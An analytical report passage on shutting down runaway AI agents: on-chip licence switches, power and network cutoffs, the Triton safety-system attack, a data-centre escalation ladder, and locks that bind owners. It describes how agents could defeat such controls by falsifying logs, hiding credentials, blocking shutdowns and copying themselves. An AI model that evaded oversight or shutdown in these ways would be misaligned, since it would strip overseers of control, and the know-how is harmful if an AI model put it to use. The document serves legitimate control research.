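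5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts the logic it controls.

Petrie calls this a deadman's switch, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection. The owner doesn't need a permanent connection, because they could carry the challenges and licences in and out on a storage device.

The design deals with most of the tricks that defeat a lease on an ordinary server. Setting the clock back doesn't help because the block counts operations, not minutes. Restoring a saved copy of the machine doesn't restore the allowance, which exists only in the circuit. The chip holds no private key for root to copy. An agent with root could discard the licences as they arrive, but that would only stop the chip sooner. But a chip left idle with the power on keeps its allowance, so an owner who expected a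 shutdown could presumably save some chips for later.

The switch also can't stop one agent without stopping everything else on the same chip, because the authoriser approves a chip without knowing what it runs. Petrie suggests that later versions could license particular models. When the chip is switched off, the server's ordinary processor keeps working, along with any program on it that doesn't need the GPU.

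### Checking the numbers

The most important claim about hardware overhead holds up. A compact circuit for checking signatures has about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 per block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

This figure is a share of the chip's transistors, which Petrie treats as a share of its area. It excludes the wiring that carries challenges and licences to and from the blocks. Petrie accepts that fitting thousands of blocks into the layout could complicate the design work. This is probably a bigger drawback than the space the blocks take up.

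A footnote about repeated challenges contains a mistake. If a block ever generated the same random number twice, its owner could reuse an old licence. To estimate the risk, Petrie counts all the licences that authorisers might issue in five years:

1,000 blocks per chip × 1,000,000 chips × 2 licences a day × 5 years × 365 days = 3.65 × 10¹²

The paper gives 36 × 10¹², ten times the correct figure of 3.6 × 10¹². Dividing the correct figure by the 2¹²⁸ possible numbers gives a chance of about 10⁻²⁶ that a new challenge matches an old one, not 10⁻²⁵. Petrie may have assumed 10,000 blocks per chip, as in the estimate of area, which would produce the printed total. The error doesn't matter, because both chances are negligible.

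The quality of the random numbers matters far more. If a flaw left a generator with only 40 unpredictable bits instead of 128, it could produce about 1.1 × 10¹² different numbers, fewer than the licences in Petrie's count. Someone with enough old licences could then expect to find matches. Petrie proposes combining several sources of randomness in each block to make such a flaw less likely.

### Whether a thousand blocks are safer than one

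An attacker usually has to succeed only once to compromise a computer, so its defenders have to stop every attempt. Petrie argues that security blocks reverse this, because an attacker would have to get past "every single security block" without damaging the chip.

Suppose the blocks fail independently and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of defeating any given one. The chance of defeating all 1,000 is then 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. The attacker would ruin about 23,000 chips for each one unlocked, far too many to build a working data centre this way.

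But Petrie also writes, later in the same paper, that an attacker would need to disable "the majority" of the blocks. The two requirements are very far apart:

| Blocks the attacker must defeat, out of 1,000 | Chance of success at 99 per cent per block |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.004 per cent |
| At least 990 | About 58 per cent |
| At least 980 | More than 99 per cent |
| At least 501 | Virtually certain |

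The argument therefore depends on how well a chip works with a few dead blocks. Petrie says that any broken part will make the overall computation faulty, which is true if that part handles all the data. But manufacturers routinely sell chips with some faulty sections switched off, and an attacker might be able to switch off the sections whose blocks they had not defeated. If a chip can lose even 2 per cent of its blocks and still do useful work, most of the calculated benefit disappears. A designer could prevent this by making every route through the chip pass through several blocks. Petrie recommends this for a different reason, to stop people from finding routes that no block controls.

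The other weak assumption is that the blocks fail independently. They are thousands of copies of one circuit, so a design mistake is present in all of them. If there is a 5 per cent chance that one flaw defeats every block, the attacker's overall chance of success is slightly above 5 per cent, whether the chip has 1,000 blocks or 10,000. Adding blocks protects well against attacks that must be repeated on each one, such as physically editing the circuits or disturbing them with a laser, but not against a shared flaw, a back door added to the design before manufacture, or a stolen signing key.

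Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on each chip, some with different cryptography and some with none. This should restore part of the independence, as long as each kind is strong enough by itself. One kind looks weaker than Petrie calculates. Its block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each challenge requires 50 of them. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know up to half of the secret. Petrie reasons that the eavesdropper would then have to guess about 25 bits, which takes 2²⁵ attempts, or roughly a year at one attempt per second.

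That figure assumes every challenge is of average difficulty. An attacker who received a new challenge after each guess would sometimes get an easy one. The attacker has an even chance of knowing each requested bit and guesses half the unknown ones correctly, so the chance of getting any one bit right is 0.75. The chance of getting all 50 right is 0.75⁵⁰, or about one in 1.8 million, so at one attempt per second the block would last about three weeks. The block could avoid this by limiting how often it issues new challenges.

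The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret private project with a billion dollars to spend on unlocking chips in large numbers. A government that holds the chips and unlocks them openly is a harder case. An agent or intruder with root but no physical access to the chip is much weaker than either, and even the firmware version of the off-switch would be a strong control against it unless the signed firmware had a flaw.

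### Nvidia's objection

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip it made for the Chinese market. The regulator claimed that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely, according to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025).

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In August, its post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that its chips don't have kill switches and never should. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) attributes the post to Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr. Reber calls a built-in switch "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because it creates a single point of failure that the user can't remove. Nvidia's GPUs run in medical scanners,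 air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, where a malicious shutdown could be dangerous. Reber also recalls the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip with a backdoor for officials. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its existence undermined users' confidence.

Supporters reply that this criticism describes bad designs. CNAS says operating licences do not need secret monitoring or insecure back doors, and would apply mainly to the specialised chips in data centres. CNAS (2024) later cited the Secure Enclave as an example of a mechanism that protects customers. This security module in iPhones and MacBooks blocks unauthorised operating systems and helps deter theft.

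Buyers would know about the licence, so it answers the complaint about secrecy well, but it doesn't answer the complaint about control. Reber compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, and a licence that a regulator can withhold is very similar. Supporters want the licence precisely because it gives regulators this control.

Petrie's chip has thousands of checks, but they all depend on an outside authoriser, which can itself be a single point of failure. Petrie notes that someone who steals the signing keys can license any chip, and someone who destroys every copy of them disables all the chips permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to sign.

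A hostile party could trigger the switch without the keys by blocking renewals. It could attack the authoriser's servers, cut the network or take over the owner's computers that relay the messages. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that operators have time to find another route for renewals, but this would delay a legitimate stop order by just as long.

The authoriser would also have to sign about 23,000 licences every second, based on Petrie's figures of a million chips, 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block per day. Ordinary power failures would add sudden peaks, because the allowances return to zero when the power goes off. A data centre with 100,000 chips would then need 100 million new licences before it was fully working again. The AWS outage of October 2025 showed how badly a queue of renewals can go wrong.

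On balance, Nvidia's objection is strong against a single key held by one government and weaker against a key carefully divided among several holders. But no arrangement of keys can guarantee that a switch that works against an unwilling owner will never shut down a legitimate owner's chips. That risk is easier to justify for chips that train the largest models than for chips in a hospital.

Nvidia has not rejected all hardware controls. In September 2026 it announced Sentry. *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026) describes it as a watchdog on a separate processor, the BlueField-4. Nvidia says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent crosses its permitted boundaries. Sentry enforces rules on the agent without making the GPU depend on an outsider's permission, as a chip licence would. It could improve protection against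 an agent that gains root on the main processor, provided the agent can't also get the credentials that manage Sentry.

### What existed by late 2026

The technology closest to use can help locate a chip but doesn't shut it down. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated this on H100s. Google was already tracking its own AI chips in its data centres by 2025, according to Reuters.

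| Technology | Status | Can an outsider use it to stop the chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware with rollback protection | In Nvidia's H100 | No |
| Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring tool | Announced in December 2025 | No; customers use it to monitor their own chips |
| Location checks by timing | Prototypes on H100s | No |
| Sentry | Announced in September 2026 | No; it stops agents |
| Firmware licence | Published design | Yes, if the owner installs it |
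| Security blocks | Published design | Yes |

PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs* reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, planned a bill in 2025 that might have kept chips from starting up in restricted countries. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) was milder. It would have required exported chips to verify their location, but would only have asked officials to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. A House committee approved its own version 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

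By June 2026, the text had moved further from an off-switch. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a Michigan congressman's proposed addition to the annual defence bill, states that nothing in it directs officials to require a kill switch or physical changes to hardware for location checks. It doesn't expressly forbid a kill switch, but it exempts chips inside the United States, so it would do nothing about an American company's runaway agent. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis of a draft of the act by CSIS, another Washington think tank, found that the draft left even slowing chips to a later study.

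The chip industry resisted the location checks too. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety, which supports the act, replied that Nvidia had already described software checks as technically feasible. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him the same in private, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

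In November 2026, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the defence bill. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that Congress was still considering its options on December 3. Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. Of these bills, Foster's is the closest to the CNAS proposal.

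Even a quick decision would take years to have much effect. If chip makers started in January 2027, the first hardened chips would arrive between mid-2028 and early 2031, based on the CNAS estimate. Older chips would stay in use, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that a significant share of the world's computing power would remain outside any such system during a long transition.

Emberson and Owen, cited by Petrie, estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had an off-switch, chips without one would provide half of the total computing power after ten months and a sixteenth after 40. But the old chips would be as powerful as before. An owner who wanted to avoid the switch could keep them, and an agent that needed only a few GPUs could run on them for as long as they worked.

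## Cutting power and network with independent equipment

An administrator can defeat a stop signal, a watchdog or a local lease check because some software on the machine has to act before the stop takes effect. Cutting the power avoids this problem because a processor can't execute instructions without electricity, no matter what someone with root access has done to the kernel. It also works on older AI chips, many of which may never get a built-in off-switch.

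Unplugging the network needs no cooperation either, but it stops only the work that depends on the connection, so an agent with an open-weight model on its own server would keep running. Disconnection leaves the server's memory intact for investigators and is easy to reverse.

A power cut doesn't remove anything the agent has hidden in the start-up files, and many servers restart automatically when power returns. The power therefore has to stay off until someone has rebuilt the disk from a clean copy.

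### What independence requires

Suppose the company fits a switch that cuts the server's power when the agent's spending passes $100. The switch is independent of the agent only if it shares no wiring, logic, accounts or people with the server.

The power switch has to cut every source of power. Servers often have two power supplies on different circuits, and a battery may feed both. If the switch is between the mains and the battery, opening it leaves the server running on the battery. The network cutoff also has to cover wireless links and the management controller's own network port.

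Separate logic means that both the decision to cut the power and the facts behind it come from outside the agent's server. If the switch reads the spending total from a file on the server, an agent with root can keep the recorded total at $60, just as it could with the watchdog.

Separate accounts matter whenever a computer operates the switch. They can also matter for a manual switch, such as a breaker in a locked room. If the door uses the company's central login system, an intruder who controls that system can make the breaker hard to reach.

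If one technician holds both the server's password and the key to the electrical cabinet, an attacker could get past both controls by deceiving that one person. Splitting the two jobs avoids this, but the company then needs another person on call at night.

### Emergency stops in factories

Engineers have long had rules for stopping machines that could injure someone. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The last column gives a rough equivalent for a server.

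| Category | What happens in a factory | Equivalent for a server |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The stop immediately removes power from the motors and other moving parts | Pulling the plug |
| 1 | The controls bring the machine to rest under power, then remove the power | An orderly shutdown, then a power cut |
| 2 | The controls bring the machine to rest and leave the power on | Pausing a virtual machine |

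An emergency stop must be Category 0 or 1, depending on the machine's risks, and must override every other function in all operating modes. Resetting the button must not restart the machine, but only allow someone to restart it with a separate command. This last rule is meant to keep a system stopped, which most software shutdown controls do badly.

Category 1 is sometimes safer than Category 0 because a motor with power can brake a heavy saw blade that would otherwise keep spinning. A database also benefits from a minute to finish writing its records. But an agent with root could prevent the server from finishing an orderly shutdown, so the power switch would need its own timer that cuts the power after, say, 60 seconds, even if the shutdown hasn't finished. In that time, the five agents in Deochake's test would have made about 235 tool calls. Category 0 is therefore the better choice against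 an agent that may be hostile, even though it risks losing data.

Older editions of the standard required a Category 0 emergency stop to use only hardwired electromechanical parts. Newer editions also allow programmable safety controllers, which are more flexible but run software that someone can change.

### Four switches for one server

A company can cut a server's power with a breaker on the wall, a hardwired relay, a networked power strip or the server's management controller.

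| Switch | Who can operate it | What root on the server can do to it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall breaker | Anyone who can reach it | Nothing | Somebody has to be there |
| Hardwired relay | Whoever controls the wire to it | Nothing, if the wire is separate from the server | Whatever is at the other end of the wire |
| Networked power strip | Anyone with its login | Attack it over the network, if the two share one | Its password and firmware |
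| Management controller | Anyone with its login | On many servers, change its settings and accounts | Its password and firmware, and its link to the server |

A relay is a switch that an electromagnet operates. In a fail-closed design, current through the electromagnet holds the contacts together against a spring. If someone presses the stop button or the wire breaks, the current stops and the spring pulls the contacts apart, which cuts the server's power.

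The company could combine a relay with a lease. A small separate controller would check the issuer's signed renewals and supply current to the relay only while the lease was valid. The agent could block the renewals, but that would only cut its own power sooner. It also couldn't save a copy of the power for later, as it could with a decryption key. The controller is a computer, so the company would have to keep the controller's programming port off the agent's network.

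A networked power strip and a management controller are more convenient because an operator can use them from home. But both are computers with their own passwords, firmware and administrators, and whoever controls one can turn the server back on.

The management controller is the less independent of the two. It is on the server's circuit board, and many servers let root on the main operating system configure it through an internal connection. To use it as a shutdown control against an administrator, an operator has to restrict that connection and put the controller on a separate network.

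Flaws in the controller's firmware are another problem. In March 2025 AMI, whose MegaRAC firmware runs on management controllers from several server makers, issued a fix for CVE-2024-54085, a flaw with a severity score of 10 out of 10 that let an attacker take control without a valid login. In June 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The listing doesn't show how often this happened, or whether anyone used the flaw to keep a server running against its operator's wishes. But an intruder who took over a controller this way could have done so, and could also have switched off servers that the operator needed.

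An operator can use a remote switch for routine stops and keep a breaker for emergencies. But the breaker is a poor backup if the only person who can reach it relies on the remote switch's alarm to know when to trip it.

### The Triton attack

A chemical plant usually has one set of controllers to run the process and another, the safety instrumented system, to shut it down. The safety controllers monitor the plant for conditions such as dangerous pressures and temperatures. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report from an industrial security company, explains that safety controllers usually connect to equipment that can prevent the ordinary controllers from continuing to run the process. The safety controllers can also put that equipment into a safe state if their own processors fail.

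In 2017, intruders got into the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant, which Hart Energy names as the Petro Rabigh complex on the Red Sea. The plant used Triconex safety controllers made by Schneider Electric. According to Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, these controllers monitored systems for managing burners and recovering sulphur, where a malfunction could have caused explosions and released toxic gas.

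The intruders started in the company's office network. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reports that they were there for at least a year before they gained access to the safety system. The company had not properly separated the safety system's network from the others, so the intruders could move from the office network to the plant's operational network and then to the safety controllers. On the way, they took over an engineering workstation, a computer that staff used to program the controllers.

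A key switch on each controller's front panel should have remained as a physical barrier. The workstation could reprogram a controller only when its key was in the "program" position, and somebody had to walk to the controller to turn it. According to the podcast Darknet Diaries, the walk from the control room took ten minutes, and someone had left six controllers in the program position, probably out of laziness.

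The intruders loaded malicious software, later named Triton, onto the controllers. It used a previously unknown firmware flaw to gain supervisor rights, which gave the intruders something like administrator access to the plant's shutdown control. They might have been able to make it ignore dangerous conditions.

A mistake in the attackers' code led to their discovery. According to an article reposted by InfoSec News, the safety system halted the plant in June 2017, and the owners blamed a mechanical fault. In August, several more controllers tripped and shut the plant down again. This time the owners called in investigators, who found Triton. Jeffries and colleagues explain that the controllers had started a safe shutdown when a check on their code failed.

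The fail-closed design worked well. The controllers stopped the plant when their code failed a check, instead of letting it run unprotected. But the plant was also lucky, because more careful intruders might have passed the check. The US Justice Department later charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute over the attack.

Triconex controllers also have three processor modules that vote on each output, and the controller removes any module whose output differs from the other two. If each module had an independent 1 per cent chance of giving a wrong output, at least two would be wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time. But all three modules run the same program, so voting does not protect against an intruder who loads the same altered program onto all of them.

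Even a failed attack was expensive for the owners, who lost production during the shutdown and the investigation. Dragos considers a false shutdown the easiest result for an attacker to achieve, since almost any noticeable change to a safety system makes operators stop and investigate. Causing physical damage takes much more knowledge of the particular plant, including its other safeguards. A fail-closed control therefore gives an attacker a fairly easy way to stop something, which is a risk worth accepting in a plant that could explode.

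### What the key would have prevented

Dragos says the intruders could not have made arbitrary changes to the controllers' program if the key had been in the "run" position. Likewise, according to a US government advisory in GCVE, a public database of security flaws, the malware needs the key to be in the program position. Nobody could have turned the key over the network, so leaving it in "run" would probably have kept Triton off the controllers. The intruders would still have had free access to the plant's other networks.

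The key could only protect against Triton being installed. According to a US government analysis quoted by Chemical Facility Security News (2018), once Triton was on a controller, it could change the memory and run code whatever the key's position. Turning the key back to "run" would not have removed it. The key's restrictions are apparently enforced by the firmware, so altered firmware can bypass them. The old MacBook camera light had a similar weakness, because its wiring depended on firmware that an intruder could replace.

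Engineers also have to reprogram safety controllers occasionally. If they do it two days a year, the key is in the program position about 0.5 per cent of the time. An intruder who tries on one random day would almost certainly fail, but the intruders in Saudi Arabia had been inside the company for at least a year and could have waited for one of those days. During those two days, the plant's protection depends on keeping the safety network disconnected from everything else.

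Schneider advised isolating the safety network, using the key's program position only when configuring the controller, and always removing the key and locking it away, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also recommended an alarm on operators' screens whenever a key is in the program position. The alarm would help if someone forgot the key, but an intruder who controlled the operators' computers could presumably hide it.

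Dragos notes that a shared network saves on wiring and support and lets staff use the safety sensors' data in ordinary operations, which helps explain why plants connect these systems. A firewall that lets data out but blocks programming commands keeps most of this benefit, though engineers then have to go to the safety workstation in person to make changes. One-way links and completely separate networks are safer still.

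Jeffries and colleagues recommend adding layers of protection that do not depend on reprogrammable controllers, such as pressure relief valves, and note that safety logic built from relays is less at risk of cyberattack. In 2022 the FBI warned, in a notice from its internet crime centre (IC3), that sophisticated attackers would probably continue to target safety systems from any manufacturer.

### Six steps for a data centre

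Stopping an AI agent in a large data centre involves more equipment and more people than stopping one server. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, sets out an escalating series of possible responses in the United States, with cutting the power last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
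|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or the firm using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it or revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | It has credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
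| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Network companies and the data centre | Someone misses one of many connections, or the legal powers don't fit |
| 6 | Disconnect the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with an invented case. A medium-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent on rented computers. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the firm false logs, so monitoring shows nothing wrong. It keeps creating new credentials, so nobody has a complete list to revoke. The model's developer has no control over the adapted version or the computers it runs on.

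If each of the five steps before the power cut had an independent 30 per cent chance of failing, all five would fail about 0.24 per cent of the time. But Colgan and colleagues argue that a hostile system would try to make several steps fail at once, by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown, falsifying what they see and compromising the computers that would carry out the order. The chance of needing the power cut, the sixth step, could then be far higher.

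Their report concerns a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, the situation in which a power cut would be most useful. It applies less well to a worse emergency, in which officials might quickly disregard the usual obstacles.

### Backup power

The sixth step would cut off grid power, but data centres have expensive equipment for surviving that loss. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running without the grid.

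NERC sets reliability standards for the North American grid. Its *Incident Review* of a fault on July 10, 2024 describes how backup power works. When the voltage drops, batteries take over almost instantly, but they are meant to last only until the grid recovers or a backup generator starts. Some sites instead use a heavy flywheel, which keeps generating electricity while a diesel engine starts.

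That evening, a failed part on a transmission line caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. Many data centres had controls that switched the site to backup power after three dips within about a minute and kept it there until someone reconnected it by hand. Data centres using about 1,500 megawatts left the grid, and most of that demand did not return for hours.

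On July 22, 2026, data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts switched to backup power after a power line failed in Northern Virginia, according to PJM, which operates the grid there and in much of the eastern United States. It was the largest event of its kind in PJM's history.

Neither event tested whether data centres could keep running indefinitely without the grid, because their operators could reconnect when they wanted. Generators eventually run out of fuel, but that can take days, and an agent could do a great deal in that time. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages* cites Virginia's environmental agency on data centres that used backup power for several days after a substation fire in 2025.

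Cutting the grid connection would barely affect some planned data centres. In July 2026, Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* reported that one risk-analysis firm was tracking 12 projects that would get most of their power on site, with an announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts. A smaller off-grid data centre in Virginia had just lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and run on diesel generators instead.

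The effective place to cut the power is therefore inside the building, between the backup supply and the computers. Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button, mainly for fires, that disconnects the batteries too. But only people with access to the building can use it, so this method depends on the operator's cooperation, as in the fourth step of the ladder. If the operator refuses, officials would need legal authority to compel cooperation. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) reports that getting a court order could take long enough for an agent to copy itself elsewhere.

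### The costs of an abrupt stop

Cutting power to a server erases its memory, including unfinished work and evidence of what the agent was doing. It can also leave files half-written. On a rented server, other customers may lose work too, and in a data centre one switch may stop services that hospitals or banks depend on.

Cutting power to a large site can also disturb the electricity grid. Power stations must match demand continuously, so when thousands of megawatts of demand disappear, frequency and voltage rise. In July 2026, data centres using 2,970 megawatts disconnected from the grid, and the resulting voltage disturbance caused others using 1,099 megawatts to disconnect too. Total demand on the PJM grid fell by almost 4 per cent. Operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the grid had no serious reliability problems.

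That is fairly reassuring about disconnecting a single site, but the risk grows with the amount of demand disconnected. NERC adds that restoring a lot of demand too quickly can also cause problems. For a very large data centre, the grid would benefit from something like a Category 1 stop, in which the operator reduces demand over several minutes before removing the power, but those minutes would also give the agent time to act.

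Regulators are writing rules about sudden disconnections from the grid, for reasons unrelated to runaway AI. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to the federal energy regulator in November 2026. PJM wants data centres to stay connected through minor faults. This would make accidental switches to backup power rarer, but data centres would still have their batteries and generators if someone deliberately cut the grid connection.

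The backup equipment can fail. Malik (2026), in *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers*, reports that rapid swings in AI's power use are making batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out. Some sites might therefore stop when grid power is cut, but people planning a shutdown could not rely on this.

### Finding the hardware

Cutting power or network connections requires knowing which building to disconnect. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so Colgan and colleagues expect the places that could run a dangerous system to be smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train one.

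In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider the same problem for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. They list what governments would need to halt dangerous AI development worldwide and rate each measure's readiness. "High" means no technical hurdle remains, "medium" means the measure needs significant work, and "low" means it lacks even a working prototype.

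| Measure | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Track shipments of AI chips | High |
| Inspect data centres and watch them continuously | High |
| Monitor or restrict chips at the data centre, including with kill switches | High |
| Concentrate AI chips in a few registered data centres | Medium |
| Build location tracking into chips | Low |
| Build usage limits into chips | Low |
| Monitor or restrict personal computers | Low |

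The grade for location tracking is out of date, since developers have demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100. Otherwise the pattern of grades fits the evidence on shutdown controls fairly well. Governments could fit a switch to a known building with existing technology, but the measures for reaching unknown or scattered hardware are mostly unfinished. The high grades also concern only technology. Even with simple cameras, inspecting every large data centre worldwide would need international agreement.

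In an emergency, investigators might trace a system through its internet address. Barnett and colleagues describe an optimistic case in which the system has spread to only a few data centres that are easy to find. In their pessimistic case, many copies are running on personal computers or a network of hijacked machines, and tracking them all down could be "effectively impossible".

*There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges a similar limit. Its case for energy controls is strongest where dangerous AI depends on large, concentrated and visible sites, such as those that train the biggest models.

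### Copies on other machines

Cutting a server's power stops everything running on it, but doesn't affect copies of the agent elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues say that their analysis applies only to agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves, and that some agents seem able to move to almost any device.

How quickly an agent can move to another machine depends on how much data it must copy. Sending a one-terabyte model over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection takes at least 13 minutes, during which someone who notices the transfer could pull the cable. But if the agent uses a supplier's model, it may need to copy only a small program, some notes and a working key, which takes seconds. The supplier can stop those copies, wherever they are running, by withdrawing the model.

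If each copy has its own model, responders have to cut off every one. Suppose they have a 95 per cent chance of finding and cutting off each copy. Their chance of getting them all is about 60 per cent with ten copies and about 0.6 per cent with 100.

Software can also keep copying itself during the response. Suppose ten copies exist, each starts another every six hours on average, and computers to run them are easy to find. If responders take an average of four hours to cut off each copy, fewer than one copy should remain after two days. If they take 12 hours, about 550 copies should exist by then. The power switches work equally well in both cases, so the result depends on how fast people can find the machines.

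Several of MIRI's measures would improve those odds. Barnett and colleagues suggest that cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms check who their customers are, which would make it harder for a copy to rent a computer or earn money to pay for one. Fixing common software flaws in advance would leave fewer machines to hijack, and better tracking of AI chips would shorten the search.

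Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could stop a system that had spread widely across personal computers. They suggest research into last resorts such as shutting down parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, or attacking the infected machines with cyber weapons. A regional blackout would not stop copies outside the region, and it would cut power to hospitals, water pumps and the responders' own computers.

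Responders who know of several copies should block the copies' network connections and credentials before or as they start switching off machines. A copy that is still online could detect that another has stopped responding and start a replacement, as the program Friar Tuck did for Robin Hood at Xerox. Xerox's staff had an easier case because they knew both programs were on one machine.

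## When the machine's owner is the one to be stopped

Cutting the power to a server is easy if its operator agrees, but the person in possession of a machine may be the one resisting the shutdown. For example, a regulator may want to stop a model that a company wants to keep running, or a dealer may want to disable a stolen tractor.

An owner has all the control over the software that an intruder with full administrative access has, and can also open the case, attach a probe to the memory or wire around a relay without setting off an alarm. Unlike an intruder, an owner doesn't have to finish before someone notices, and can spend a year on one lock. Owners can buy ten identical machines and ruin nine while learning to unlock one. They can hire experts, often legally, and if the lock is still too strong, they can replace the locked part or the whole machine.

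The argument that a software control works only with an administrator's consent therefore also applies to the owner and any control in the owner's building. A control can bind the owner only if someone outside holds the authority to keep the machine running and supplies something the owner can't make, copy or do without. Manufacturers have tried for decades to build such controls into ordinary products, with mixed results.

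### Polish trains

In 2022, SPS, an independent Polish repair company, was overhauling Impuls trains for a regional railway, Koleje Dolnośląskie. Newag, which had built the trains, had bid for the contract and lost. After the overhaul, the trains seemed to be in working order but would not move.

SPS hired three members of Dragon Sector, a Polish team known for winning hacking contests. They copied the software from the trains' control computers and worked out what it did. In December 2023, they told the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Germany, that one version immobilised a train that had spent at least ten days at the coordinates of certain workshops, including SPS's. Other versions reacted to a replaced part or to a date. The team also found an undocumented sequence of button presses in the driver's cab that released a lock. Newag denies installing the locks and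 has sued the researchers.

Whoever wrote the locks relied on nobody looking for them. The train's own software triggered the locks and contained the means of undoing them, so the experts needed nothing from Newag. The secrecy kept trains out of service for months and cost the railway a lot of money, but it stopped working once somebody had read the code.

### Stolen tractors and phones

In spring 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. CNN, citing a local businessman, reported that some of it travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves found that the dealer had locked it remotely. The businessman said that the thieves were looking for experts to bypass the lock and could still sell the machines for parts.

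The thieves weren't legal owners, but they had the machines, time and a reason to hire help. The report shows only that the lock worked at first. That August, a security researcher known as Sick Codes showed at the DEF CON hacking conference that someone who opened up a Deere tractor's touchscreen console could gain root access to it. He did not use a remotely locked machine, so the demonstration is only indirect evidence that the thieves could have defeated the lock. A remote lock also depends on a message reaching the machine. If the thieves had removed the antenna first, the message might never have arrived, a weakness that a lease would avoid.

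Phone locks have worked better. Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013. When someone erases a locked iPhone and tries to set it up again, the phone has to contact Apple's servers, which won't activate it without the previous user's password. Because Apple keeps the record of the lock on its own servers, a thief with full control of the phone still can't change it.

A June 2014 report by New York's attorney general compared the six months before and after the launch. In San Francisco, robberies of iPhones fell by 38 per cent, while robberies of Samsung phones, most of which had no such lock, rose by 12 per cent. iPhone robberies were therefore about 45 per cent lower than if they had followed Samsung's trend. But some thieves probably switched to Samsung phones, so the lock's effect on phone robbery as a whole was smaller.

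The lock discourages theft even though people sometimes defeat it. Thieves trick victims into giving up their passwords, and they sell locked phones for parts, which is why Apple extended the lock to some parts in 2024. A flaw in the start-up code of iPhones sold between 2011 and 2017 also let people bypass the lock, but the bypassed phones often had no mobile service. A stolen phone that can't make calls is worth much less, which puts off many thieves but would not stop an owner who needed only one working machine.

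### Game consoles

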